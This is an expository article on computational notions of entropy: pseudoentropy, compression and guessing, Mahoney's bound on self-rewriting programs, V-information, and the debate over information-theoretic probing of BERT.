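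### Indistinguishability, compression and guessing

Several definitions of a source's entropy are equivalent for an observer with unlimited time but not for one with a time limit. Most work comparing them uses min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely outcome. If that outcome has probability p, the min-entropy is log₂(1/p). *Entropic measures of quantum information* (Rubboli, Regula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loaded die whose six faces have probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. Its Shannon entropy is 2⅛ bits, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because a guesser who always names the first face is right half the time.

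Under Yao's original definition, a source has Yao entropy k if no efficient pair of programs can compress its typical outputs below k bits and then restore them. Barak and colleagues made this precise by requiring that any efficient pair that compresses to ℓ bits restore an output with probability at most 2^(ℓ−k), plus a small error term.

High HILL entropy implies high Yao entropy, because compressing a string, decompressing it, and checking whether it comes back unchanged is a test. If strings from a source pass more often than strings from any source with k bits of min-entropy could, the test distinguishes that source from all of them, so its HILL entropy is below k. The reverse implication is harder to settle, since a source might be easy to distinguish from high-min-entropy sources and still hard to compress.

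Barak and colleagues added a third definition, metric entropy. HILL entropy requires a single high-entropy source Y to match X on every efficient test, while metric entropy lets Y depend on the test. This requirement is weaker, but for polynomial-size circuits the two are nearly equivalent. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a test and the other picks a high-entropy source. If for every source some test distinguishes it from X, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a single random mixture of tests that distinguishes X from all the sources. An average of 8n/δ² tests drawn from this mixture approximates it to within about δ, where n is the length of the strings. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, that means combining 80 million circuits, which is polynomial but large. The original proof had a gap, which other researchers showed how to close in 2008 and Barak and colleagues acknowledged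 in a 2011 erratum.

Metric entropy and HILL entropy can differ widely for an observer with little memory who reads a string once from left to right. Suppose the string is a short random block repeated many times. No single test by such an observer can check the whole repetition, so for any one test, some high-entropy source passes about as often as the repeated block does. The metric entropy is therefore close to the full length of the string. But many tests can each compare one bit per block with the bit at the same position in the previous block. No single high-entropy source passes them all, so the HILL entropy is tiny.

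Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin (2007), in *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility*, separated HILL entropy from Yao entropy when the observer also has a public random string. Each sample from their source consists of a generator's output and a zero-knowledge proof, a string that shows any checker that a seed for this output exists without helping to find it. For an n-bit seed, few strings have valid proofs, and checking a proof is quick, so the HILL entropy is at most 3n + 1 bits (385 bits for n = 128), however long the generator's output is.

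The output remains incompressible even though the proof makes it recognisable. An efficient program can fake a proof for a truly random string if it also chooses the public string, and no efficient test can distinguish the resulting string, proof and public string from genuine ones. A program that compressed the real outputs would therefore compress the random ones, which is impossible. If the generator's output is a million bits long, the Yao entropy is at least a million bits. The result assumes that a standard problem about square roots modulo a product of two primes is hard. Hsiao and colleagues also showed that a suitable extraction method recovers nearly all of this Yao entropy as pseudorandom bits, many more than an analysis based on HILL entropy would guarantee. They left open whether the two measures differ without the public string.

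They also named a fourth measure, unpredictability entropy. X has k bits of it given Z if no efficient algorithm that has Z can guess X with probability above 2⁻ᵏ. The definition includes a tolerance that allows X to be replaced by something indistinguishable from it. The measure is of interest only when there is a Z, because without one it equals min-entropy. The best guess is then the likeliest value of X, which a small circuit can have built in.

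HILL entropy implies at least as much unpredictability entropy, which in turn implies at least as much Yao entropy. The first two can differ greatly, as they do for the input x of a one-to-one one-way function f. Given f(x), x may have large unpredictability entropy because it is hard to find, but its HILL entropy is essentially zero because anyone can test a candidate for x by applying f to it.

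This difference matters when turning a hard-to-guess secret into a key that looks random. If the tests may have an advantage of at most ε, the hard-core bits of Goldreich and Levin give a key of up to k − 2 log₂(1/ε) bits from k bits of unpredictability entropy. For k = 128 and an ε of about one in a trillion, that is 48 bits. Skórski, Golovnev and Pietrzak (2015), in *Condensed Unpredictability*, proved that if guesses of the secret are easy to check, one can instead derive a k-bit key with k − 3 bits of HILL entropy. However, the guarantee covers only circuits more than 2²ᵏ times smaller than those the original secret resists. For k = 128, the secret would have to resist circuits with more than 2²⁵⁶ gates, so the shorter key is often the better choice.

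Pseudoentropy also depends on the assumed strength of the observer. *A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy* (Skórski, 2013) showed that, for a fixed source, accepting security weaker by a factor of 2ᶜ can raise the pseudoentropy by C bits. Researchers have since extended these measures to quantum systems. *Fully Quantum Computational Entropies* (Avidan, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) defined computational versions of min- and max-entropy, and *Computational relative entropy* (Meyer, Raza and colleagues, 2026) derived an entropy that gives the best rate of efficient compression.

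### Pseudoentropy as a measure of hardness

Yao's theorem connects perfect unpredictability with perfect apparent randomness. Vadhan and Zheng extended it in 2012 to values that are only somewhat hard to predict. Suppose an observer tries to guess a value Y from n bits of data X, where Y is at most a constant multiple of log n bits long. Then no efficient algorithm guesses Y with probability noticeably above 2⁻ᵏ if and only if Y is indistinguishable, given X, from some Z with k bits of conditional min-entropy.

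Suppose that Y is one bit, fully determined by X, and that the best efficient algorithm guesses it correctly 75% of the time. By the theorem, Y looks like a bit that even an observer with unlimited computing power could guess only 75% of the time. Such a bit might be known with certainty in half of all cases and be a fair coin flip in the other half. For single bits this was already known as the hard-core lemma, which Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 and Thomas Holenstein later sharpened. The theorem must be restricted to short values because the input x of a one-way function f, which is long, can be very hard to guess from f(x) and still have no HILL entropy.

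Vadhan and Zheng also proved a version for Shannon entropy that separates what is hard to compute from what is truly random. Suppose an efficient algorithm takes X and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. Its relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode Y using those probabilities instead of the correct ones. They showed that Y has at least k bits more pseudoentropy than entropy, given X, exactly when every efficient algorithm has a relative entropy of at least k bits, up to a negligible amount.

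An efficient algorithm can do no better than give each value of a hard-core bit a probability of one half. An unlimited observer would know the bit and need no code, so the waste is 1 bit, which is also the gap between pseudoentropy and entropy. If the bit is easier, and an efficient algorithm can give the correct value a probability of 90% in nine cases out of ten and 10% in the tenth, the waste is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or 0.47 bits. Any observer, with or without a time limit, needs 1 bit to encode a fair coin flip unrelated to X, so its gap is zero.

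These two theorems had separate proofs. Zheng generalised the second to a family of entropy measures in 2014, but his proof needed smooth functions and so excluded min-entropy. In 2024, Sílvia Casacuberta, Cynthia Dwork and Vadhan derived both theorems from multicalibration, a concept from research on algorithmic fairness. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. Multicalibration requires this within every group of cases that an efficient test can pick out. The new proofs were simpler, but for a value of ℓ bits the size of the predictor was a polynomial in n raised to the power 2^ℓ, an exponent that reaches 1,024 with only 10 bits.

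Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, showed that the theorems hold without full multicalibration, provided the predictor matches the data on efficient tests and satisfies a weaker form of calibration suited to the entropy measures in question. For Shannon entropy and min-entropy, the computation required then grows polynomially with 2^ℓ, with an exponent that no longer depends on ℓ. Hu and Vadhan also proved that the larger amount of computation is unavoidable for arbitrary entropy measures, so the reduction depends on choosing measures that are easy to compute.

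Their theorem covers a whole set of measures with one predictor. For a given limit on the tests, an efficient algorithm takes X and produces a random value in place of Y. Up to small errors, and for every measure in the set, this algorithm is the best efficient predictor of Y, and its output is the most random value that the tests cannot tell from Y. Switching from Shannon entropy to min-entropy changes the number of bits assigned to the observer's ignorance, but not the best efficient prediction.

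### Why pseudoentropy is only a lower bound

The words "at least" in the definition of pseudoentropy cannot be replaced by "at most". Haitner, Reingold and colleagues (2021) note in *Inaccessible Entropy I* that every distribution on n-bit strings, even n fair coin flips, is indistinguishable from one whose entropy is at most a power of log n.

A counting argument shows why. Suppose we draw a long list of samples from a source of a million coin flips, and let Y be a random entry from the list. For any one test, the acceptance rate on the list is close to the rate on the source, just as an opinion poll is close to the views of the population. The list has to work for all tests at once, but the number of circuits of a given size is limited. A circuit with a billion gates takes about 64 billion bits to describe, so there are at most about 2^64,000,000,000 such circuits. With about 2 × 10²² samples,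 some list matches the source to within one part in a million on every one of them. Choosing Y from that list takes fewer than 75 bits of entropy.

So a million coin flips look like a source with 75 bits of entropy to every circuit with a billion gates. This does not mean anyone could replace the coin flips with 75 random bits, because the argument shows only that a suitable list exists, and the list is far too long to store in such a circuit. The useful quantity is the largest entropy that a source appears to have. If "pseudoentropy at most k" meant being indistinguishable from a source with at most k bits of entropy, nearly every source would have low pseudoentropy.

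For an upper bound, Haitner and colleagues introduced accessible entropy, which concerns the program that produces a string rather than a test that examines it. Suppose a program picks a random 1,000-bit string x, prints a 256-bit hash of it, and then prints x. Given the hash, x still has at least 744 bits of real entropy, since many strings share each hash. But if the hash function is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two strings with the same hash, then after printing the hash the program can produce only the x it started from, so the accessible entropy of x is practically zero. Cryptographers use this gap between real and accessible entropy to build digital versions of a sealed envelope, in which the sender cannot change the message and the receiver cannot yet read it.

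### What a rise in pseudoentropy means

Barak and colleagues give an example in which extra data makes pseudoentropy fall. Under Shannon's definition, a pair of variables has at least as much entropy as either one alone. In the example, a pseudorandom generator expands a 128-bit seed into a million bits, which have a pseudoentropy of a million. When the seed is appended, an observer can compress the whole string to the seed and restore the rest by running the generator, so the string's Yao entropy is at most 129 bits. The example requires a pseudorandom generator, and hence a one-way function. If efficient algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, Shannon's rule would hold again.

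The generator raises the apparent entropy by hiding where the bits came from, and revealing the seed lowers it again. Meyer and colleagues write that limited observers can be "fooled to believe that distributions are more random than they actually are". For someone who knows the seed, the output was never random, and running the generator reveals only digits that were tedious to compute. The data-processing inequality still applies to someone who does not know the seed, so the digits carry no more information about anything than the seed does.

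Encrypting a book has the same effect. Shannon estimated that English is about half redundant, so a text stored in a million bits with no other waste has an entropy of roughly 500,000 bits. Encrypted with a 128-bit key, it appears to have a million to anyone without the key. Encryption has raised the pseudoentropy by half a million bits, but the reader now knows less about the story. Learning lowers pseudoentropy. When someone inverts f and works out a hard-core bit, the apparent entropy of that bit falls from 1 to 0 for that person.

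## The argument that a self-improving program gains almost no information, around 2010

A pseudorandom generator's seed determines every bit of its output, however random it looks. Likewise, if a program rewrites itself without outside input, its first version determines all the later ones. Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, used this kind of observation to argue that self-improvement has narrow limits.

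Mahoney (2008) first raised the matter in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a post on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. He asked for a simple simulation of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which agents make themselves more intelligent and so become better at making further improvements. The agents had to work out how to improve without outside advice or an outside test to select the best of them. One argument he listed against the possibility was that "a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity". A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and algorithmic complexity is another name for Kolmogorov complexity.

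Peter de Blanc replied that the claim is false. His counterexample is a machine that builds a copy of itself but adds one to a model number stored in its memory. The series of machines never ends, and no two are the same. Only finitely many machines are as simple as the first or simpler, so some later machine must be more complex than the first. The machine that built the earliest such machine is no more complex than the first, so it has built something more complex than itself. McCabe (2008) quoted this reply, agreed with it, and pointed to the correct theorem, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. Complexity can therefore grow from one version to the next, and Mahoney's later result concerns how slowly it grows.

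### Mahoney's model

Mahoney announced a draft paper on the list in September 2008, along with a self-improving program that he called "rather trivial". Yampolskiy (2015) describes the model in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* and cites a 2010 version of the paper, titled *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*.

In the model, a goal is a function that scores every possible output. A program has t steps to run, and its output counts as 0 if it has not finished by then. The program has the goal if extra time never lowers its score and enough extra time always raises it. One program improves on another if both have the same goal and the first scores higher for at least one value of t and lower for none. Given the input −1, a program prints another program. A program P₁ is recursively self-improving if it prints P₂, P₂ prints P₃, and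 so on forever, with each program improving on the one before.

Very simple programs can meet Mahoney's definition of recursive self-improvement, apart from details of timing. Suppose the goal is to print a large number, and version i prints i × t when given t steps. With 1,000 steps, the first version scores 1,000 and the second scores 2,000. Given −1 instead, each version prints a copy of itself with i raised by one. The versions differ only in a counter, like de Blanc's machines.

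A list member called Denis (2008) objected that "rewriting itself" is an illusion, because there is no substantial difference between a program and its data. An ordinary program could keep the changing code in its memory and run it from there. Mahoney agreed that under his definitions, a program that rewrites itself does not differ from a simple program whose output would improve if it had more time. He then suggested that the real distinction was the absence of outside information, so he excluded machine learning, human education and evolution from self-improvement. He asked how to express this idea formally.

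### The bound

Anyone who has P₁ and the number n can rebuild the nth version. The instructions are to start with P₁, run the current program on −1, replace it with whatever it prints, and do this n − 1 times. These instructions have a fixed length c that does not depend on P₁ or n, so

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c.

Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits. The description also has to show where n ends and the code for P₁ begins, which takes about 2 log₂ log₂ n more. For a billion rewrites, n has 30 binary digits. That length, 30, is 11110 in binary, and writing each of its digits twice, followed by 01 as an end mark, takes 12 bits. After a billion rewrites, the program's shortest description is therefore at most 42 bits longer than at the start, plus the constant.

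Doubling the number of rewrites adds only about one bit. If we ignore the constant, a program that rewrote itself a billion times a second would need about five billion years before the bound allowed a gain of 100 bits.

Those bits also have little to do with learning. They encode n, which anyone rebuilding the program needs in order to know when to stop. In the counter example, the billionth version differs from the first only in containing that number.

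Yampolskiy reported Mahoney's result as a complexity of at most O(log n) for the nth version, which means at most a constant multiple of log n once n is large. The length of P₁ does not appear because it stays fixed as n grows. He inferred that only "a very limited amount of knowledge gain" was possible in practice. He also mentioned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had considered logarithmic returns, but Yudkowsky was discussing how much capability a system might get from reinvesting its intelligence, not the number of bits needed to describe it, as Mahoney was. Yampolskiy also repeated the claim that a Turing machine cannot output a more complex one, although de Blanc had refuted that claim seven years earlier.

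Yampolskiy treated the bound as one obstacle among many, including the physical limits of computers and the build-up of undetected errors, and not as decisive. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he says that his earlier paper leaned towards expecting a singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence.

### From description length to capability

The bound is valid, but it limits the length of a program's shortest description. It limits what a program can do only if more capable programs have longer shortest descriptions. McCabe had already doubted in 2008 that Kolmogorov complexity was the right quantity. He wrote that a billion PCs probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's, but that their usefulness is not necessarily that close. If the PCs are identical, their complexity differs from a single PC's by only the 40 or so bits needed to specify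 how many there are.

A Twitter user called Anton later stated the premise openly. He defined intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions and argued that a program that predicts more of the world must be more complex. He concluded that a program cannot emit a more intelligent one, because it cannot emit a more complex one. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes this argument and replies that an ideal reasoner can have a short description, while a poor reasoner may need a long one because its particular mistakes take many bits to specify.

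One commenter compared two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred observations of the path and draws straight lines between them. The second computes a parabola from the ball's starting position, its starting velocity and the Moon's gravity. If each observation consists of a time, a height and a distance, the first program stores 300 numbers, while the second needs only five and predicts better. A program that replaced its table of observations with the parabola would improve while its complexity fell.

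In chess, the premise fails even for perfect play. A program with only a few pages of code can find the best move in any position by trying every legal move, evaluating each resulting position in the same way, and choosing the move that turns out best for the side to play. The search would eventually finish, because the rules end any game that goes on too long without a capture or a pawn move. No opponent could play better, but the program would take far too long to run. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking 20 moves ahead for each side means examining 30⁴⁰, or about 10⁵⁹, lines of play. At a billion billion lines a second, that would take about 4 × 10³³ years, and many games last longer than 20 moves. Programs that play well at a usable speed are longer, because they store numbers for judging positions they cannot search to the end.

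Suppose the search program rewrote itself by working out the best move in every position and storing the answers in a table. The new version would play perfectly and instantly, but it would be hardly more complex than the search program, which can generate the whole table. Programmers have built such tables for all chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, and players consult them to find out whether an endgame is won. Although the tables fill many terabytes, they follow from the rules alone, so by Kolmogorov's measure they add almost nothing to the rules.

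Mahoney had considered chess himself in June 2008. He imagined an agent that makes a randomly modified copy of itself and plays against it, and the loser dies. After many rounds the survivor should play very well, but he noted that improvement would stop if the agents ever solved the game. That limit comes from chess and is unrelated to log n. An agent that reached it would play as well as the few-page program that searches exhaustively, but would do so in a reasonable time.

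In his 2015 paper, Yampolskiy also suggests that self-improving systems might all converge on one design, because they would try to run faster by reducing their code to the smallest program with the greatest attainable ability. This conjecture conflicts with the premise, since the most capable version could then be shorter than earlier ones. He lists the relationship between intelligence and minimum code size as an open question.

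The premise does hold for one kind of capability, predicting sequences. A commenter on the reply to Anton pointed to a 2006 report by Shane Legg, an AI researcher, on how complex a program must be to predict complex sequences. For any program that predicts the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program gets every digit wrong, yet describing the sequence takes only the program itself and a short extra instruction. So a program that can eventually predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must have roughly that complexity itself. By Mahoney's bound, a billion rewrites without input can raise that level by only about 40 bits plus a constant.

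This limit on information is real, but it applies to sequences designed to defeat the program, and a program may start far below it. A million-bit program that at first predicts almost nothing could improve enormously before its complexity limited it. Some commenters thought that Anton had in mind a first program that was already the shortest possible for its level of accuracy. There is no reason to expect a program written by people to be that short. Mahoney cited the same report by Legg in another message, *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, where he asked whether a simpler program could use brute-force computation to make up for having less knowledge. In chess, it could if it had unlimited time.

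### Time, randomness and outside data

The bound assumes that computation time doesn't matter, but unpacking the short description of the billionth version takes about as long as running the billion rewrites. Yampolskiy's 2015 paper gives an informal proof that self-improvement is impossible, which rests on the same assumption. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem but rewrites itself into one that can. Then the rewriting was part of a solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which is a contradiction. This follows only if "can solve" means "can solve given unlimited time". A program that takes a day to answer a question can, without contradiction, spend a month rewriting itself into one that answers such questions in a second.

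Mahoney's bound also requires the rewriting to be deterministic. If the program flips coins, the description of the final version may have to include the results, so a billion flips can add up to a billion bits. By the data-processing inequality, those bits add no information about the outside world. If the rewriting and the test of its success are both efficient, a good pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed must work about as well as the coins, because a noticeable difference in success would be a way to tell the two apart. With the generator, the final version's complexity exceeds the first's by at most about 170 bits plus a constant, so the coins could raise the bound a millionfold without noticeably changing what the program achieves.

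Outside data can raise the bound and also teach the program something. If the program reads a gigabyte of data, the limit on its complexity rises by up to 8 billion bits. Even a single yes-or-no verdict from outside after each rewrite changes the limit's growth from logarithmic to linear, since a billion verdicts can add a billion bits. Evolution and a child's learning both take in outside data, so the bound does not restrict them in this way, though another commenter on the reply to Anton objected that his argument would make them impossible too. McCabe thought the whole question was moot because any real device receives input of enormous complexity.

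A program that gets no outside judgments needs another way to tell whether a new version is better. Mahoney proposed testing versions on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring the product of two random 1,000-digit primes. He doubted that a program could choose suitable problems itself, since people's only reason for believing that factoring is hard is that many have tried and failed to find a fast method.

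Present-day systems rarely work in such isolation. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system that critiques and revises its own output relies on an external signal, such as the result of running code, a retrieved document or a formal solver's answer. Retrieved documents can add as many bits to Mahoney's bound as they contain. A solver's answer follows from the question, so the solver adds at most the length of its own code, however many questions it answers. Beyond that, it only saves the program computation.

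## Usable information for a limited family of predictors, from 2020

Kolmogorov complexity and Shannon's measure both ignore reductions in the computation needed to use data. Yet much of machine learning consists of making such reductions, by turning raw data into a form from which a simple predictor can read off the answer. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that takes these reductions into account. They replaced Shannon's unlimited observer with a fixed family of predictors, called V, and measured how much a piece of data helps the best predictor in the family.

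### V-entropy and V-information

A predictor f receives an input x and returns a probability for each possible value of a target Y. It must also return probabilities when it gets no input, written ∅. Its loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the value that occurred. If it rains, a forecaster who gave a 50% chance of rain loses 1 bit, and one who gave a 90% chance loses 0.15 bits.

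The V-entropy of Y is the lowest average loss that the family can reach without input, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest it can reach with X:

H_V(Y) = inf E[log₂ 1/f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[log₂ 1/f[X](Y)]

Here "inf" means the lowest value that predictors f in V can approach, even if none of them attains it. The V-information from X to Y is the reduction,

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

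The only condition Xu and colleagues place on the family V is optional ignorance. If any predictor in V can output a distribution P, then V must also contain a predictor that outputs P whatever its input. This lets a forecaster ignore a broken barometer instead of having to follow it and doing worse than without it. V-information is therefore never negative. The condition also makes V-information zero when X and Y are independent, because every forecast made in response to an irrelevant X is also available without X, and the average loss of those forecasts cannot be lower than the loss of the best one.

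If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. A predictor's average loss is the true entropy plus the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the predictor's probabilities. An unrestricted family includes the predictor that uses the true probabilities, which makes the relative entropy zero, so the lowest average loss in the family is the true entropy.

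A much smaller family gives R², the share of the variance in Y that linear regression explains. Each predictor in this family turns x into a bell curve centred on a linear function of x, with the variance fixed at 1/2. Apart from a constant, its loss is the squared error, so the V-information equals R² times the variance of Y. (The unit is the nat, which comes from natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.)

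In this case, V-information also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose parents' heights explain half of the variance in their children's adult heights, which have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The V-information is 50 nats if we measure the children in centimetres and 0.005 nats if we measure them in metres, because the fixed bell curve is far too narrow for heights in centimetres and far too wide for heights in metres. If the heights follow a joint normal distribution, the mutual information is 0.35 nats in either unit. Adding bell curves of every width to V would bring the V-information to 0.35 nats as well. Enlarging V can therefore reduce V-information, even though it never raises V-entropy. V-information is guaranteed not to exceed mutual information only if V can represent the overall distribution of Y, so that H_V(Y) = H(Y).

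### Estimating V-information from data

Mutual information between complicated objects such as images is notoriously hard to estimate from samples. One popular estimator cannot report more than the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at once, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024. To estimate V-information, one finds the predictors in V with the lowest average loss on the sample, with and without the input, and subtracts. Xu and colleagues proved that if all log-probabilities lie between −B and B, then with N samples and a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

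4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

The quantity R is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can fit pure noise. It typically shrinks as 1/√N and is larger for more flexible families.

For linear predictors with inputs and targets of length at most 1, the paper's bound limits the error to 0.38 nats with 10,000 samples, at 98% confidence. This is a weak guarantee, since the V-information in this setting cannot exceed 0.5 nats. With a million samples, the bound falls to 0.04 nats. It does not depend on the number of input variables, so it holds for very high-dimensional data.

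In one experiment, Xu and colleagues used 20-frame videos of two moving digits. When the digits moved by a deterministic rule, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so Shannon's measure could not be used to determine the order of the frames. V-information, computed for a family of image-generating neural networks, fell irregularly as the distance between frames grew. Xu and colleagues could use it to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

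### One bit from an exclusive-or

Processing can raise V-information, as a small example shows. Let A and B be independent fair coin flips with values 0 or 1, and let X be the pair (A, B). Let Y be their exclusive-or, A⊕B, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The family V contains the logistic predictors that are linear in the bits. Each predictor has fixed weights w₀, w₁ and w₂, computes a score s = w₀ + w₁A + w₂B, and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A positive score favours 1 and a negative score favours 0.

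Without input, the best forecast is one half, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. The input does not help. A good predictor would need negative scores for (0,0) and (1,1) and positive scores for (0,1) and (1,0). But the scores in each pair add up to 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂, so both pairs have the same average score, m. The loss is a convex function of the score (its graph curves upwards), so for a given m the average loss is lowest when all four inputs get the score m. The predictor then ignores the input, and its average loss is at least 1 bit. Hence H_V(Y|X) is 1 bit and I_V(X→Y) is zero.

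A program can replace the first bit with the exclusive-or, turning (A, B) into (A⊕B, B). A predictor with the score −10 + 20 × (first bit) then assigns a probability of 99.995% to the right answer, for a loss of less than 0.0001 bits. Larger weights bring the loss as close to zero as we like, so the V-information is now 1 bit.

The mutual information is 1 bit throughout, since the original pair determines Y and the replacement is reversible. Applying the same replacement again restores (A, B), and the V-information falls back to zero. A reversible computation can therefore create or destroy V-information without changing the mutual information.

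V-information also depends on direction. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be its square. Shannon's measure gives 0.92 bits in both directions. A logistic predictor linear in X gets no information about Y, because Y has the same value at −1 and 1, so the best slope is zero. When predicting X from Y, a logistic predictor with three outputs can use everything that Y reveals about X, so the V-information is the full 0.92 bits.

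Xu and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with one-way functions, but their example requires the predictor to produce its own guesses. Suppose instead that a predictor sees h(x), where h is a one-to-one one-way function, and only has to report the probability of any candidate for x that it is given. It can test the candidate by applying h, as with HILL entropy, so its loss is zero and the asymmetry disappears, although the predictor never finds x.

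### When processing cannot help

A logistic function of (A⊕B, B) is generally not a logistic function of (A, B), so the program that computed the exclusive-or did something that no member of V can do. In general, let t be any processing step, and write f∘t for the predictor that applies t to its input and then applies f, and that behaves like f when it has no input. The family V is closed under t if f∘t belongs to V whenever f does. For such a family, the data-processing inequality returns:

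I_V(t(X)→Y) ≤ I_V(X→Y).

The proof uses the fact that the loss of f on the processed data t(X) equals the loss of f∘t on the original data X. So H_V(Y|t(X)) is the lowest loss on X among predictors of the form f∘t, with f in V. All of these predictors belong to V, and the lowest loss in part of a family cannot be below the lowest loss in the whole family, so H_V(Y|t(X)) ≥ H_V(Y|X). The V-entropy H_V(Y) involves no input, so processing does not change it. Subtracting both sides of the inequality from H_V(Y) shows that processing cannot increase the V-information.

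Closure is sufficient but not necessary, since the composed predictors may happen to do no better on the data in question. Without closure, the same argument gives the exact size of any rise. If V∘t is the family of all predictors f∘t, then

I_V(t(X)→Y) = I_{V∘t}(X→Y).

A rise in V-information is therefore the advantage that V∘t has over V on unprocessed data, and it comes from computation done outside V. If we add to the logistic family every logistic predictor that takes (A⊕B, B) as input, the enlarged family is closed under the replacement, because making it twice restores the original bits. The V-information is then 1 bit before and after the replacement.

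If V contains every polynomial-time predictor, no polynomial-time processing can raise V-information, because processing the data and then running a predictor still takes polynomial time. A polynomial-time generator can raise pseudoentropy even for polynomial-time observers, but it does so by making its output harder to predict, whereas processing that raises V-information makes the target easier to predict.

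Xu and colleagues describe such a rise as a violation of the data-processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) reply in *Data Checklist* that nothing is violated, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. They are right that the rise does not violate Shannon's theorem, which concerns mutual information. If V can represent the overall distribution of Y, the theorem also implies that no processing of X can raise its V-information about Y above the original mutual information between X and Y.

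### The dispute over probing language models

In 2020, researchers used the data-processing inequality to question a common way of studying what grammatical information language models encode. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, represents each word as a list of several hundred numbers that depend on the whole sentence. Researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts a grammatical property from these numbers, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb, to find out what the numbers encode. Many preferred simple probes because a powerful one might learn the grammar from its own training examples and reveal little about BERT.

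Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected this preference. They argued that to probe is to estimate the mutual information between a representation R and a property T. If L is the average loss of a probe, then

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − L,

so each probe gives a lower bound, and the most accurate probe gives the best one, however complex it is.

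But their definition also made the method look pointless. BERT computes R from the sentence S by a fixed procedure, so R can have no more mutual information with T than S has. Pimentel and colleagues also assumed that BERT never gives two sentences the same representation, which is plausible because long lists of real numbers are rarely identical. S is then a function of R, so R and S have the same mutual information with T. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far a sentence determines its grammar and reveal nothing about BERT.

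Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues in eleven languages showed that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, a system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. In English, a word's part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty, and a probe on BERT left 0.23. In Turkish, the fastText probe left 0.23 bits and the BERT probe left 0.36. BERT's representation determines the word, and therefore the word's fastText numbers, so it cannot have less mutual information with the part of speech than fastText does. Pimentel and colleagues attributed such results to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. They called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but did not attempt one, though they noted in a footnote that the work of Xu and colleagues might already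 provide it.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the theorem but rejected the definition of probing, concluding that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". If every sentence had its own arbitrary serial number, the numbers would have as much mutual information with grammar as BERT's representations do, but nobody could use them. Hewitt and colleagues argued that a probe estimates V-information, where V is the family of predictors the probe belongs to, and that BERT's representations are better than serial numbers because BERT's processing has made the information about grammar easier to use.

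They also extended V-information to measure what a representation adds to a baseline B, such as a word's context-free representation:

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R).

The usual method trained one probe on R and another on B and subtracted the results, which penalised R for losing anything that B already supplied. The new method gives B to both probes. For an unlimited observer, the two methods would agree whenever R determines B, but for linear probes they differ. ELMo, another language model from 2018, has two layers that use context. Under the usual method, the first layer had 0.20 bits more information about part of speech than the baseline, and the second had 0.16. Under the new method, the first had 0.22 bits more and the second 0.20. Much of the apparent decline between the layers was therefore in information that the word itself supplies.

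This reply explains why BERT is worth probing, but it makes every result depend on the choice of V. Hewitt and colleagues treat that choice as a hypothesis about how a network stores a property, rather than naming one correct family, so success with a linear probe suggests simple storage. The choice can matter a lot in practice. On three datasets, Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one type of neural network. The representations hid it well from that type, but other types could usually extract more information about it.

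### Bayesian mutual information

Two of the researchers who had applied the inequality to BERT soon proposed a different answer. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, thought it arbitrary to restrict the probe, and restricted its data instead. Their observer is a Bayesian agent with prior beliefs about how Y depends on X, which it updates on N examples, d. Its Bayesian mutual information is

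I_θ(X→Y | d) = H_θ(Y | d) − H_θ(Y | X, d),

where each term is the agent's average loss when reality supplies the outcomes.

This quantity can be negative. In a two-valued case of an example from Pimentel and Cotterell, X and Y are unrelated coin flips, but an agent with no data believes that Y matches X two times out of three. Without X, the agent's average loss is 1 bit. With X, its loss is log₂(3/2) half the time and log₂ 3 the other half, or 1.085 bits on average. Seeing X therefore makes its predictions worse by 0.085 bits, even though by its own beliefs it has gained 0.08 bits.

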